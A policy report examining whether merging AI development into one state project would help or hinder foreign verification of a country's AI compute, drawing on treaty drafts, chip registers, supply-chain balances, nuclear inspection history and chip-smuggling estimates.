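# Would a single state AI project make AI compute easier or harder for other countries to monitor?

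## What compute monitoring checks and what a state AI project would change

AI compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centers. Compute monitoring means checking how many of these chips a country has, where they are and what they are doing. No treaty provides for such checks yet. Researchers have been designing them since about 2023, reasoning that rival governments will limit their own AI only if each can confirm that the other is doing the same.

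A state AI project is a national programme in which the government owns or directly commands the country's most advanced AI development. Consolidation is the merging of several developers into one such project. It is not obvious whether consolidation would make a country's compute easier or harder for others to monitor. One government office may be easier to question than a dozen companies, but it also has secrecy laws, soldiers to guard its sites and no competitors who might reveal what it is doing.

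In this report, the monitoring state is the country or international body that does the checking, and the inspected state is the country it checks. Hardly anyone has studied how consolidation into a single state project would affect either, so much of the answer has to be inferred from research on AI verification, estimates of chip stocks and the record of arms control.

### Why compute is the thing to count

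Governments worried about AI care about what the models can do, but they would count chips because the alternatives are harder to monitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, compares compute with other things that large AI projects consume. Electricity has so many other uses that auditing it would mean auditing much of the economy. Algorithms and data take up so little physical space that a search for them would have to be extremely intrusive. AI chips have fewer other uses than electricity and are harder to hide than algorithms or data. Frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models, needs thousands of chips running for months, and a stock of that size is bulky, expensive and hard to pass off as something else.

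Testing the products that a country's developers release would be simpler still, but it would miss a lot. A government could secretly use an unreleased model for cyberattacks or disinformation. A dishonest developer might recognise the testers and show them a better-behaved system. And some rules concern how a developer trained a model, which the model's answers do not reveal.

Counting compute also has limits. Baker and colleagues consider only "large-scale" use, roughly thousands of high-end chips over several months, and suggest that a practical threshold might be hundreds of thousands of chips. This excludes smaller uses, although they concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when it runs on few chips. The threshold also becomes less effective each year, as better chips and algorithms reduce the hardware needed for the same result. Baker and colleagues therefore see verification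 as a way to watch the frontier while others prepare defences, and doubt that it could hold back a given capability forever.

### The four checks

Monitoring starts with a declaration, in which the inspected state formally reports its chips, its sites and their uses. Suppose a treaty requires a safety test on every large model, and a country declares three data centers, each with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips (100,000 H100-equivalents, or H100e). The country says the northern site trains a language model, the southern site answers users' questions and the eastern site runs weather simulations.

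Baker and colleagues break the monitoring state's task into four checks, and this invented country could fail any of them.

| What the monitoring state has to establish | How the example country could cheat |
|---|---|
| Declared uses are as reported | The eastern site is training a model; there are no weather simulations |
| Declared uses obey the rules | The northern site trains the model it reported, but nobody ran the safety test |
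| Known data centers have no unreported uses | The southern site's work for users occupies 60,000 H100e, and the other 40,000 train a model that appears in no report |
| No hidden data centers exist | A fourth site, in the west, holds another 80,000 H100e |

Inspectors looking for hidden capacity need to check declared data centers too, because an undeclared hall of chips inside one is as useful to a cheat as a hall at a separate site. They also need to look for large stocks of chips spread across many small locations.

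A trustworthy declaration is correct, meaning that everything in it is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. The fake weather simulations make the example declaration incorrect. The western site makes it incomplete, and would even if everything it said about the other three sites were true. The missing safety test affects neither property, because a country can correctly and completely declare that it has broken the treaty. Baker and colleagues based their scheme on the one that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the world's nuclear inspectorate, uses for nuclear material.

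Proving that a country's declaration of its chips is complete differs from proving that it is correct. Inspectors can check what a country says about a declared site by visiting it, but they can't visit any one place to confirm that no undeclared site exists. Much of the disagreement over state projects comes from this difference, because a government that answers for all its chips may be very good at proving its declaration correct and no better than anyone else at proving it complete.

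If all four checks succeed, it follows logically that the country has not used compute on a large scale in breach of the rules. If one fails, the others cannot make up for it. A country that wants to cheat will look for the check it is most likely to escape, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance at the weakest point:

P(detection) ≈ min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄)

where each p is the probability that one of the checks would expose a violation aimed at it. Say that the first three checks each catch a cheat 90 percent of the time and the search for hidden sites 30 percent of the time. Overall detection is then about 30 percent. Now let consolidation raise the first three to 95 percent and lower the last to 20. The average across the checks has gone up slightly, from 75 percent to about 76, and the monitoring state is worse off, because the cheat builds a hidden site and faces odds of 20 percent.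 The numbers are made up, but the arithmetic rules out answering the question by listing the advantages and disadvantages of a state project and seeing which list is longer.

The formula is an approximation. Hiding a data center costs far more than misreporting an existing one, so a government short of money or chips might misreport even if that is riskier. It could also cheat a little in several places at once. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the amount that would count as a violation overall.

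Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods for carrying out these checks. Three rely on hardware, either security features inside the chips or monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. The hardware still needs a good deal of research, so in the near term a monitoring state would rely on people, and a state project would change who those people work for.

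### Four changes inside the word "nationalization"

Commentators use "nationalization" for anything from a small government shareholding to a secret government laboratory. Four separate things can change: who owns the chips, how many operators run them, how many sites house them and how secret the work is.

Ownership can change while almost everything else stays the same. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) notes that the US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and cites reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 percent of its equity. He argues that states should hold such stakes passively, through a separate fund with capped or suspended voting rights. On those terms, the government would gain a share of the profits but no say over what the chips do, and a foreign inspector would find the same staff running the same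 machines as before.

Ownership also does not determine the number of operators, meaning organisations that decide what the chips run. A state programme can have many operators. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is a government research programme in AI, high-performance computing and quantum computing. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that it has 297 projects involving more than 70 institutions, whose teams typically keep the rights to their inventions. A private industry could conceivably have only one operator. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described to his staff in October 2026 a future in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs" (the most common type of AI chip).

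Baker and colleagues distinguish operators from sites. They define a cluster as a body of chips that one entity controls, possibly across many locations, and a data center as a building that may house several clusters. A merger changes the number of entities in control as soon as it takes effect, but the data centers stay the same at least until the new management starts moving chips.

Under this definition, a merger can in theory bring previously exempt compute under the rules. If ten small developers have 900 high-end chips each, none of them reaches a threshold of "thousands", so none has to declare anything. Under one command, those chips would form a cluster of 9,000, which does count. Nobody has tested how a treaty would treat such a case.

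The remaining issue is secrecy. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which countries agree to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), all AI research is made public and dozens of companies are at the frontier. A single project could also be fairly open. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging the West's work on artificial general intelligence (AI at least as able as people across all kinds of mental work), lists broad transparency about capabilities and risks among the features a well-designed project could have. Private firms already guard their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, as closely as they can.

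### The three cases

The comparison from here on runs between three arrangements.

| Case | Owner of the chips | Operators | Sites | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms under ordinary regulation | Companies | Several | Many | Commercial |
| Private firms under security classification | Companies | Several | Many | State |
| One closed state project | The state, or companies under its direct command | One | Many, at least at first | State |

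The middle case separates the effects of secrecy from those of consolidation. Comparing a secret state project directly with today's industry would make some effects of secrecy look like effects of consolidation. A government can impose secrecy on private companies without merging them, by classifying their research, vetting their employees and closing their buildings to visitors. If inspectors would already lose access to a classified private data center, that loss is not due to the merger. The difference between the first and second cases shows the effect of secrecy, and the difference between the second and third shows the effect of common command, whether it makes monitoring easier or harder.

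Open state projects, licensed national champions and joint international projects, which fall outside these three cases, matter mainly because they offer the benefits of consolidation with less secrecy.

### Where the idea stands

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Commission wanted multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, plus a defence priority rating for AI equipment. Despite the name, it did not propose that the state take over the companies or merge them, so its plan would fall under the first or second case, depending on how much of the work the government classified. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies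 are misdirecting AI policy.

China has no single project of this kind in the Commission's account either. The Commission says the Chinese state directs money and priorities from the top and has tightened Party control over research, but works through hundreds of publicly funded laboratories, many of them inside universities and private companies. It found both government-led and "ostensibly private" efforts to build advanced models. Because the latter may not be truly private, a monitoring state would have to decide whether a Chinese company was an independent operator.

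Some analysts doubt that Washington would ever go as far as a merger. They expect "soft nationalization", in which the government adds controls one at a time as its security worries grow, such as closer oversight, staff vetting, limits on the use of compute, and perhaps board seats. Seizing the AI laboratories would mean taking over parts of some of the world's most valuable corporations, and the laboratories are closely tied to the rest of those businesses. The government can also get most of the control it wants without ownership. But a government that believed superintelligence was close and dangerous would probably overcome the legal and financial obstacles to seizure. If the analysts are right, the second case deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a steady build-up of security controls would end roughly there.

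State control of AI became an ordinary political topic in 2026. In March, during a dispute between the Department of Defense and the AI developer Anthropic, Altman remarked that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. Futurism reported the remark and also quoted Alex Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir, warning the industry that it would provoke nationalization if it destroyed office jobs and snubbed the military. Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026) reports that by June President Trump was open to partial government ownership of AI companies. Opponents responded within days. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major new technology has prompted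 similar calls for political control.

The demands became more direct in the autumn. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants it taken away from oligarchs. Ackerman's title suggests the third case. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, models his proposal on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the New Deal's federal power company. He also reports interest in nonvoting public shares and in "golden shares" that would let a government veto dangerous decisions. A golden share would leave the companies separate and their chips where they are.

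AI companies are asking for regulation. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory audits, evaluators inside the laboratories and government authority to block training runs or releases. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on superintelligence the same day, and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they favoured a competitive ecosystem over a race with a single winner. These proposals fall short of a government project. No new law had followed by early December, and public reporting showed no merger of American developers under the state.

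The United States and China have not begun to discuss compute checks in public either. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two governments would open talks on AI by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American agenda on 10 November. It covered ways of testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgment in command and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Business Standard, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent did not say whether that channel was working yet.

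Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, and that Washington would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

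The published agenda covers little of what the four checks require. Shared methods for testing models would help with the second check, whether declared uses obey the rules, but only once there were rules and declarations. Nothing on the agenda concerns counting chips or finding data centers. The chip dispute may even make monitoring harder, since a country whose rival is trying to cut off its chip supply has a reason to hide how many chips it has.

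### What the main study of a single project leaves out

Forethought's note compares one Western AGI project with several, looking at racing, concentration of power and information security. Forethought expects a merger to reduce racing among Western developers but cannot tell how it would affect racing between the United States and China. Pooling the West's compute might lengthen the American lead, or it might push China to centralize too and speed up. A merger would also make power more concentrated, which is the main reason for Forethought's tentative view that it would probably do more harm than good. Security could improve or worsen. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more resources to defend them with, but it would attract more serious attacks, and if it grew large enough, it could offer attackers more ways in than several smaller projects.

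In an appendix, Forethought disputes the claim that centralization is inevitable. It argues that rising training costs favour fewer projects but need not reduce them to one, and that a government can involve itself deeply through contracts and partnerships. Forethought does not discuss, in either the main text or the appendix, how a foreign government would verify what a merged project was doing with its chips.

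Parts of Forethought's argument still apply to monitoring. Forethought wants strong security so that China cannot steal model weights, but the same guards and sealed networks would also block much of the Chinese intelligence work that Baker and colleagues count among the six methods of verification. Forethought is uncertain how a merger would affect theft, and its effect on monitoring is uncertain for the same reason, because a merged project would be harder to see into but foreign governments would try harder to do so. Forethought also observes, in discussing domestic abuses, that a single project leaves fewer outsiders with the expertise and incentive to expose malpractice. A foreign government monitoring the project would also have fewer such outsiders to rely on. If China responded to an American merger with one of its own, each government would be asking the other for access to the kind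 of facility it was closing off at home.

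## Declaring the chips when one government answers for all of them

No government has yet had to declare its AI chips to another, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for declaring them. It is part of a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt work towards superintelligence. The researchers belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that thinks such work could end in human extinction, and they describe the treaty's numerical limits as guesses. Few governments would accept the halt today, but a milder treaty could use the same procedure, which is detailed enough to compare a state project with a private industry.

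### What goes into the register

Each government would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to locate its chips and send a register to an international technical body. The register would cover every "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more than the computing power of 16 H100s in one place or on one fast network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A building with two eight-chip H100 servers would be exempt, but adding a third would bring all 24 chips into the register.

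For each cluster, the government declares the location, the types and numbers of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. It sends an updated register at least every 90 days. To move chips, it must give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval. Broken chips count as working until the body certifies their destruction, which stops a government from writing off good chips as scrap.

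The register has to name chip types because the treaty counts computing power, and chips differ in speed. For one site,

H100e = Σ (nᵢ × sᵢ) ÷ 990

where nᵢ is the number of chips of type i, sᵢ is that type's speed in trillions of 16-bit operations per second, and 990 is the speed of an H100. A hall with 1,000 H100s and 3,000 chips a third as fast holds 2,000 H100e. If the government describes the slower chips as only a sixth as fast, the declared total falls to 1,500, and an inspector who merely counts chips will find nothing wrong.

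It is harder to lie in a detailed declaration. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023), an earlier study by the RAND working paper's lead author, gives the example of Russian missiles. If Russia reports only a national total, a foreign government has to know about many bases to disprove it, but if Russia reports how many missiles each base holds, one inspection can be enough. Inspections can expose false declarations about state programmes too. When North Korea first came under nuclear inspection, inspectors found that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

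### Between the server room and the signature

Under the draft treaty, the government submits the register, so a foreign monitor would deal with a single counterpart even if dozens of companies owned the chips. Nuclear inspection works the same way. Governments require the operators of nuclear plants to keep accounts of their nuclear material, and use those accounts to report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Consolidation would not change who reports, but fewer people would handle the information between the chips and the government's report.

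In a private industry that chain can be long. Suppose a cloud company owns 20,000 chips and rents 5,000 of them to an AI developer. The cloud company has the serial numbers, but only the developer knows what the rented chips are used for. If both companies report the rented chips, the national total comes out at 25,000. If each assumes the other will report them, it comes out at 15,000. Comparing serial numbers would reveal the double count but not the omission, because neither company would have reported the missing chips' numbers.

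A state project could close that gap for the chips it owned, because one office would decide who reports what.

| Step | Several companies | One state project |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the chips | Each company uses its own system | One office can set the format |
| Describing their use | Cloud companies ask their tenants | The project describes its own work and asks any outside users |
| Checking the figures | A regulator compares company reports with sales records | The government checks its own figures |
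| Sending the register | The government | The government |
| Correcting a mistake | The government orders the company to correct it | The government corrects its own books |

The third row shows a drawback that comes with the improvements in the other rows. When the state owns the chips, it has to check its own figures, whereas a regulator can question figures reported by someone else.

Fewer reports also mean that each mistake can be bigger. Suppose a country's million H100e are split equally among ten companies, each with a 5 percent chance of leaving out a fifth of its chips. The chance that at least one company does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, but each omission hides only 20,000 H100e. A single state owner with the same failure rate has only a 5 percent chance of filing an incomplete register, but the omission would hide 200,000 H100e. The average amount missing is 10,000 H100e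 either way. These numbers are invented, and they assume that companies err independently and that a state office is no more careful than a company. But a monitoring state that tolerates small gaps and fears large ones, as the RAND paper's high threshold implies, might prefer the ten companies.

A state project would simplify the register more if the treaty set a high threshold. The project would absorb the leading developers, but probably not the universities, banks and small cloud firms that own a few dozen chips each. At a threshold of thousands of chips, most of those owners would have nothing to declare, and the project's own list might make up much of the register. At 16 H100e, they would have to declare their chips, and the government would need to run a reporting system for private owners alongside its own inventory. Scher and colleagues expect that locating clusters could become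 quite difficult below about 100 chips.

Merging the owners of AI chips does not move the chips closer together. Scher and colleagues want governments to gather chips into fewer, monitored buildings, but they see no need for public ownership. Under their proposal, large data centers would stay in place and in private hands, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into bigger facilities and use them remotely. A state project that wanted to gather its own chips would have to interrupt a commercial service, because many of the chips process customers' queries all day.

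### Who answers when the register is wrong

If inspectors find 5,000 unregistered chips, whether the government itself has broken the treaty may depend on who owned them. The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out the general rules. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, central or provincial, counts as the conduct of the state. It still counts when an official exceeds his authority or disobeys orders. If the state AI project is an organ of government, a manager who hides the 5,000 chips puts the state in breach, even if the head of government knew nothing about it.

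A state is not normally responsible for a private company's conduct unless it directs or controls that conduct or has given the company governmental powers. Otherwise, the state answers for its own failure to supervise the company, which is harder to prove. It can say that it passed a sound law and the company broke it, and the monitoring state then has to argue that the authorities should have known.

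A treaty can narrow this difference. The articles are only general rules, of which the General Assembly "took note", according to an editor's remark on the International Law Commission's *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001). Governments are free to agree on stricter ones. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each government "ensures" that every covered cluster in its jurisdiction is in a declared facility, so a company's hidden cluster could put the government in breach. Lawyers might still dispute whether "ensures" means a guarantee or a serious effort, and for stocks below the threshold the draft requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. But with wording this strict, public ownership adds little to the legal responsibility the treaty already creates.

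Direct responsibility might discourage a government from declaring its chips honestly. A government that finds that a private company has hidden chips can fine the company, correct the register and take credit for doing so. If the chips belong to its own project, correcting the register means admitting that the state broke the treaty, so officials may prefer to say nothing.

The incentives look better for private stocks of chips. A government with its own AI project needs chips, and it has security reasons to find out who else could train a frontier model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if the companies accept oversight. A state competing for the same chips would have an extra motive to adopt such a rule, which would probably help it learn more about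 private holdings.

The government might not share that knowledge, since unreported private chips would make a convenient reserve. Scher and colleagues concede that a country could deliberately undermine its own count. They propose using foreign intelligence and inspecting suspected sites, so even their plan does not rely on the register alone.

### One owner with many storerooms

All this assumes that a government knows what it owns, which the US Defense Department cannot prove to its auditors. More than 1,600 auditors worked on its accounts for the 2025 financial year and ended with a "disclaimer of opinion", meaning that the department could not supply enough reliable evidence for them to judge its figures.

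*The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026), from the Department of War Office of Inspector General, lists 26 material weaknesses that auditors found, seven of them in accounting for assets. Record systems often lacked the controls needed to record an item's location, condition and value accurately. Some assets, including some from the Joint Strike Fighter programme, had never been entered in the official system. Another weakness concerned government property held by contractors. A state AI project could have the same problem if it left its chips in the data centers of the companies it had absorbed.

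The department failed its audit in 2026 for the ninth year in a row. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026), a Reuters report, it has some 149 financial management systems, parts of which run on 50-year-old code. A single owner may therefore still use several inventory formats. A new AI project would start without that history, but it would inherit a separate asset system from every company it took over, and would have to reconcile these systems while sending the technical body an update every 90 days.

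The Pentagon's audit record is improving. A Pentagon official told Reuters that 14 of 25 units had passed. UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year*, which relays the trade publication Breaking Defense, gives 12 so far and names four more that the department expects to pass by February 2027. The Marine Corps has passed every year since 2023, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. GAO also says the audits have given the department a better view of its assets and inventory.

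A failed financial audit is also limited evidence of how well a department would count chips. Ten of the 26 weaknesses concern accounting, such as errors in recording transactions, and a chip register doesn't need prices. More importantly, the same department kept count of the missiles and bombers that the United States declared to Moscow under the START treaties, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. Baker found only "relatively minor or tenuous" Russian complaints about American compliance with these and similar agreements. The state owned all of those weapons, and both sides disclosed where they were based. This is probably the best historical argument that a secretive state owner can make a good declaration.

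However, START I allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, while a national AI project might have a million chips. Chips in use are easier to track than spare parts in a warehouse because the software that assigns them work has to keep a record of them, but unplugged chips in storage have no such record. The Inspector General's findings cover only the department's 22 unclassified reporting units. A closed AI project might well be classified, and there is no public information on how well the Pentagon counts what it keeps in secret.

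A government's chips may also be divided among agencies that do not report to one another. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties might have to cover even those uses. If the state project belongs to one ministry and the intelligence service has its own data center, the project's director can honestly sign a list that omits some of the state's chips.

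China's list could be complicated because many kinds of organizations own chips there. Private companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance operate large data centers, as do the state-owned telecom carriers China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which also sell cloud computing. Provinces and cities have sponsored their own data centers, often through local state companies. Publicly funded laboratories inside universities and companies also own chips. Merging the leading AI developers would leave many of these owners outside the project, and the central government would have to collect figures from each of them.

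China's local governments and state-owned carriers would not all have reason to report their chips accurately. A city that attracted subsidies for a data center may be reluctant to report that half the racks are empty, and one that bought chips through smugglers may be reluctant to list them at all. Legally, a provincial government's own chips already count as the state's, since Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility covers territorial units. It is less clear whether a state-owned carrier's chips do, because public ownership alone does not make a company an organ of the state. Bringing the carriers under direct state command would settle that question. But Beijing could get a single national count without merging any of these bodies, by putting one office in charge of collecting their figures.

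### Records that governments can already demand

When chips are privately owned, a determined government can still find out much of what it would know if it owned them. According to Scher and colleagues, it can pass a law requiring owners to report every cluster above 16 H100e, obtain sales records from chip distributors, interview technicians who build data centers, and send the police if it suspects that someone is hiding chips. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress and the Commerce Department bound private industry in much the same way, through a 1998 statute and accompanying regulations.

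The United States had begun to do this for AI. In 2024, as Belfield describes, American companies had to notify the government of large data centers, frontier training runs and big cloud jobs for foreign customers. He proposed adding anonymised usage reports from the largest data centers, and later inspections to check the machines against the reports. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the 2024 rules in January 2025.

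The revocation shows a weakness of relying on private reporting, because a new government can stop asking for it. A state project would have to keep some inventory for its own purposes whoever was in office. A treaty would remove most of that advantage by obliging the government to keep collecting company reports. Classification would not change this much, since companies under state secrecy can still report to their own government. The difficulty is whether the government passes the information on.

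Consolidation offers a modest gain for chips that the government is willing to declare. It could make the first register quicker to compile and remove some confusion between cloud companies and tenants. The gain is largest where reporting law is weak, and a good reporting law would also cover the many smaller owners that a state project never absorbs.

### A correct declaration beside a hidden programme

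A government that knows exactly what it owns may still leave part of it out of a declaration, as Iraq did with its nuclear programme before 1991. The Iraqi state ran the programme, so the IAEA dealt with a single counterpart that had no private company to blame for gaps in its accounts. Consolidation would give a chip monitor the same advantage. Inspectors checked the nuclear material at the sites Iraq had declared, but Baker recounts that Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons by using secret facilities that the inspections did not reveal.

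The inspectors were doing what their agreement with Iraq required. Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements, the standard arrangement for countries without nuclear weapons, were meant to verify the peaceful use of material at known facilities. Experts have suggested that the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants, and thought that most states could not build the whole chain of facilities for making nuclear fuel on their own. Baker warns that these experts usually cite little evidence. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities while under such agreements.

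These cases show that a single owner's records can be consistent at every declared site while the weapons programme is at an undeclared one. They cannot show that state ownership makes hiding more likely, because there are no private nuclear weapons programmes to compare them with.

After Iraq, governments pressed for stronger inspections, and the IAEA negotiated a template for a supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must also declare other buildings on nuclear sites, uranium mines and mills, closed facilities, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and factories for equipment such as centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some qualifications, ask for access almost anywhere else.

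Because of the additional reports, a government that cheats has to tell several consistent lies. A secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges and uranium, so the government also has to falsify its reports on the centrifuge factory and the uranium mine. If inspectors find an unreported centrifuge workshop, the omission is itself suspicious, because a peaceful programme seldom has a reason to hide one.

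Nobody has drafted an Additional Protocol for chips, but by analogy with the nuclear one, it would cover server assembly plants, chip warehouses, empty data halls and data centers under construction. In a private economy, separate companies would supply many of the required reports, including the sales figures needed for a chip balance. If a state project also took over the server makers and the builders, the government would control all the reports, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence that they were accurate.

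The nuclear version has been only partly tested. Many countries have not accepted the Protocol, and of the 132 that had it in force in 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 had undeclared nuclear material or activities. The Protocol's clearest success came in Iran, where inspectors took samples at three suspected sites and found particles of man-made uranium that the government struggled to explain. Chips leave no such residue. If a government removed its servers before inspectors arrived, it might have to explain an unusually large power connection, but samples from the site would not prove what had been there.

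## Counting chips from the factory to the data center

A register lists the chips a government admits to having. To check whether the list is complete, a monitoring state needs a count from another source, and the supply chain is the best place to get one. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and each chip passes through several firms before it is used. If those firms' records suggest that a country has two million chips and its register lists 1.6 million, the government would need to account for the other 400,000.

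### The route a chip takes

AI chips are made on silicon wafers in factories such as TSMC's in Taiwan or SMIC's in China. A wafer holds a few dozen large processors, some of which never work. A packaging plant mounts the good ones beside stacks of fast memory. A server maker such as Supermicro or Dell builds the finished chips into servers, often eight to a machine. The servers are sold, sometimes through a distributor, to a buyer who installs them in a data center.

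The number of parts one firm ships should match the number the next firm receives. Suppose a factory reports making 10,000 wafers with 60 processors on each, and 70 percent of the processors work, giving 420,000 working processors. If every finished chip needs one processor and six memory stacks, the packaging plant should use 2.52 million stacks, and the server maker should fill 52,500 eight-chip servers. If the memory supplier's records show sales of 3 million stacks to the plant, the plant had enough memory for 80,000 more chips than the factory reported.

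The extra memory might also be in storage, so monitors have to count parts as well as finished chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes how Huawei stockpiled restricted processors and memory before American export controls took effect. A country with a similar stockpile can keep assembling chips after its suppliers have stopped recording sales.

Chips are hardest to count at the two ends of the supply chain. At the factory, only the operator knows exactly how many processors worked. If the operator in the example reports a yield of 65 percent instead of 70, it can hide 30,000 working processors as scrap. At the other end, a seller's records identify the first buyer of each chip but not its current location.

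### Why follow chips and not buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend that monitors focus on the chip supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centers. They assume the cheater is a well-funded, skilled government, which is the right assumption for a state AI project. Scher also led the work on the draft treaty.

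One reason for their preference is that developers are getting better at training a single model across many sites. A government with 500,000 hidden chips could spread them over a hundred halls of 5,000, and a monitoring state that found three of the halls would have found 3 percent of the chips. The shortfall in the supply records would be the same size however widely the government scattered the chips. Scher and Thiergart also expect covert data centers to be hard to detect, and they consider the chip industry narrow enough to watch. They would monitor both chips and buildings but expect the chips to be the more reliable guide.

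Their method is to establish where the chips are on one date and then monitor them. Inspectors could do this now by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Later, inspectors might be able to verify the chips' locations remotely by timing their responses to signals from servers around the world. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a chip's response within four milliseconds of sending a signal, the chip can be at most about 400 kilometres away by cable. Someone trying to cheat could delay the response to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem closer.

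The chip signs its answers with a secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location, for example by having a device in Malaysia answer for a chip in Shanghai. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) wants Washington to require regular proof of location as a condition for importing American chips. This would not cover chips that a government makes for itself, unless a treaty required the same feature in those.

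Scher and Thiergart say that centralizing compute would make monitoring easier, because export controls that keep chips in a few countries reduce the number of governments that have to take part in an agreement. This reason doesn't apply to a state project, which would merge the owners inside one of those countries and leave the number of governments unchanged.

### The chip balance

The supply records and the register come together in a chip balance:

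unaccounted for = (made + imported) − (exported + retired + declared)

Suppose a country has made 400,000 H100e and imported 1.5 million, for a total of 1.9 million. It has exported 50,000, retired 150,000 and declared 1.6 million, which together account for 1.8 million. The remaining 100,000 H100e are unaccounted for.

That remainder may be largely the result of errors in the estimates. Suppose the monitoring state's figures could be off by 40,000 H100e for production, 75,000 for imports and 30,000 for retirements. If the errors are unrelated, the combined margin is √(40,000² + 75,000² + 30,000²), or about 90,000. The country may be hiding nearly 200,000 H100e or hardly any. Better inspection of the declared sites would not help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from imports.

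A balance of zero can also be misleading. The known figures in the example imply a stock of 1.7 million H100e. Suppose smugglers brought in another 300,000 that no supplier's records show. If the government declares all 2 million, the balance is minus 300,000, and the monitoring state discovers that it underestimated imports. If the government declares only 1.7 million, the balance is zero and the smuggled 300,000 H100e stay hidden.

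Serial numbers make it harder for the government to hide legally imported chips. Without them, it could put smuggled chips in its declared halls and send the legal ones to a secret site. If the register lists serial numbers and the seller shares its own list, the swap shows up, because legally imported chips are missing and unknown ones have taken their place. The government then has to hide the smuggled chips themselves, whatever their age or condition.

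### 50,000 missing chips in Malaysia

Journalists have drawn up something like a chip balance for Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore. The company has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since its founding in 2023, but when Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses the difference, about 50,000 chips or 111,000 H100 equivalents, as one of the largest entries in its estimate of the computing power smuggled into China.

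Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips are in China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ownership network may have ties to China. That makes diversion more plausible but doesn't show where the chips are. A balance shows how many chips are missing, but explaining why takes further investigation.

The gap showed up only when import figures were compared with the figure from the seller's visits to its customer. Nvidia has also checked buyers in China through such visits. One broker's order for 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to confirm that the equipment was properly installed.

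### How Epoch AI estimated the smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total AI compute and 3 percent of the world's. Every smuggled chip has to leave legitimate trade and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total at both points.

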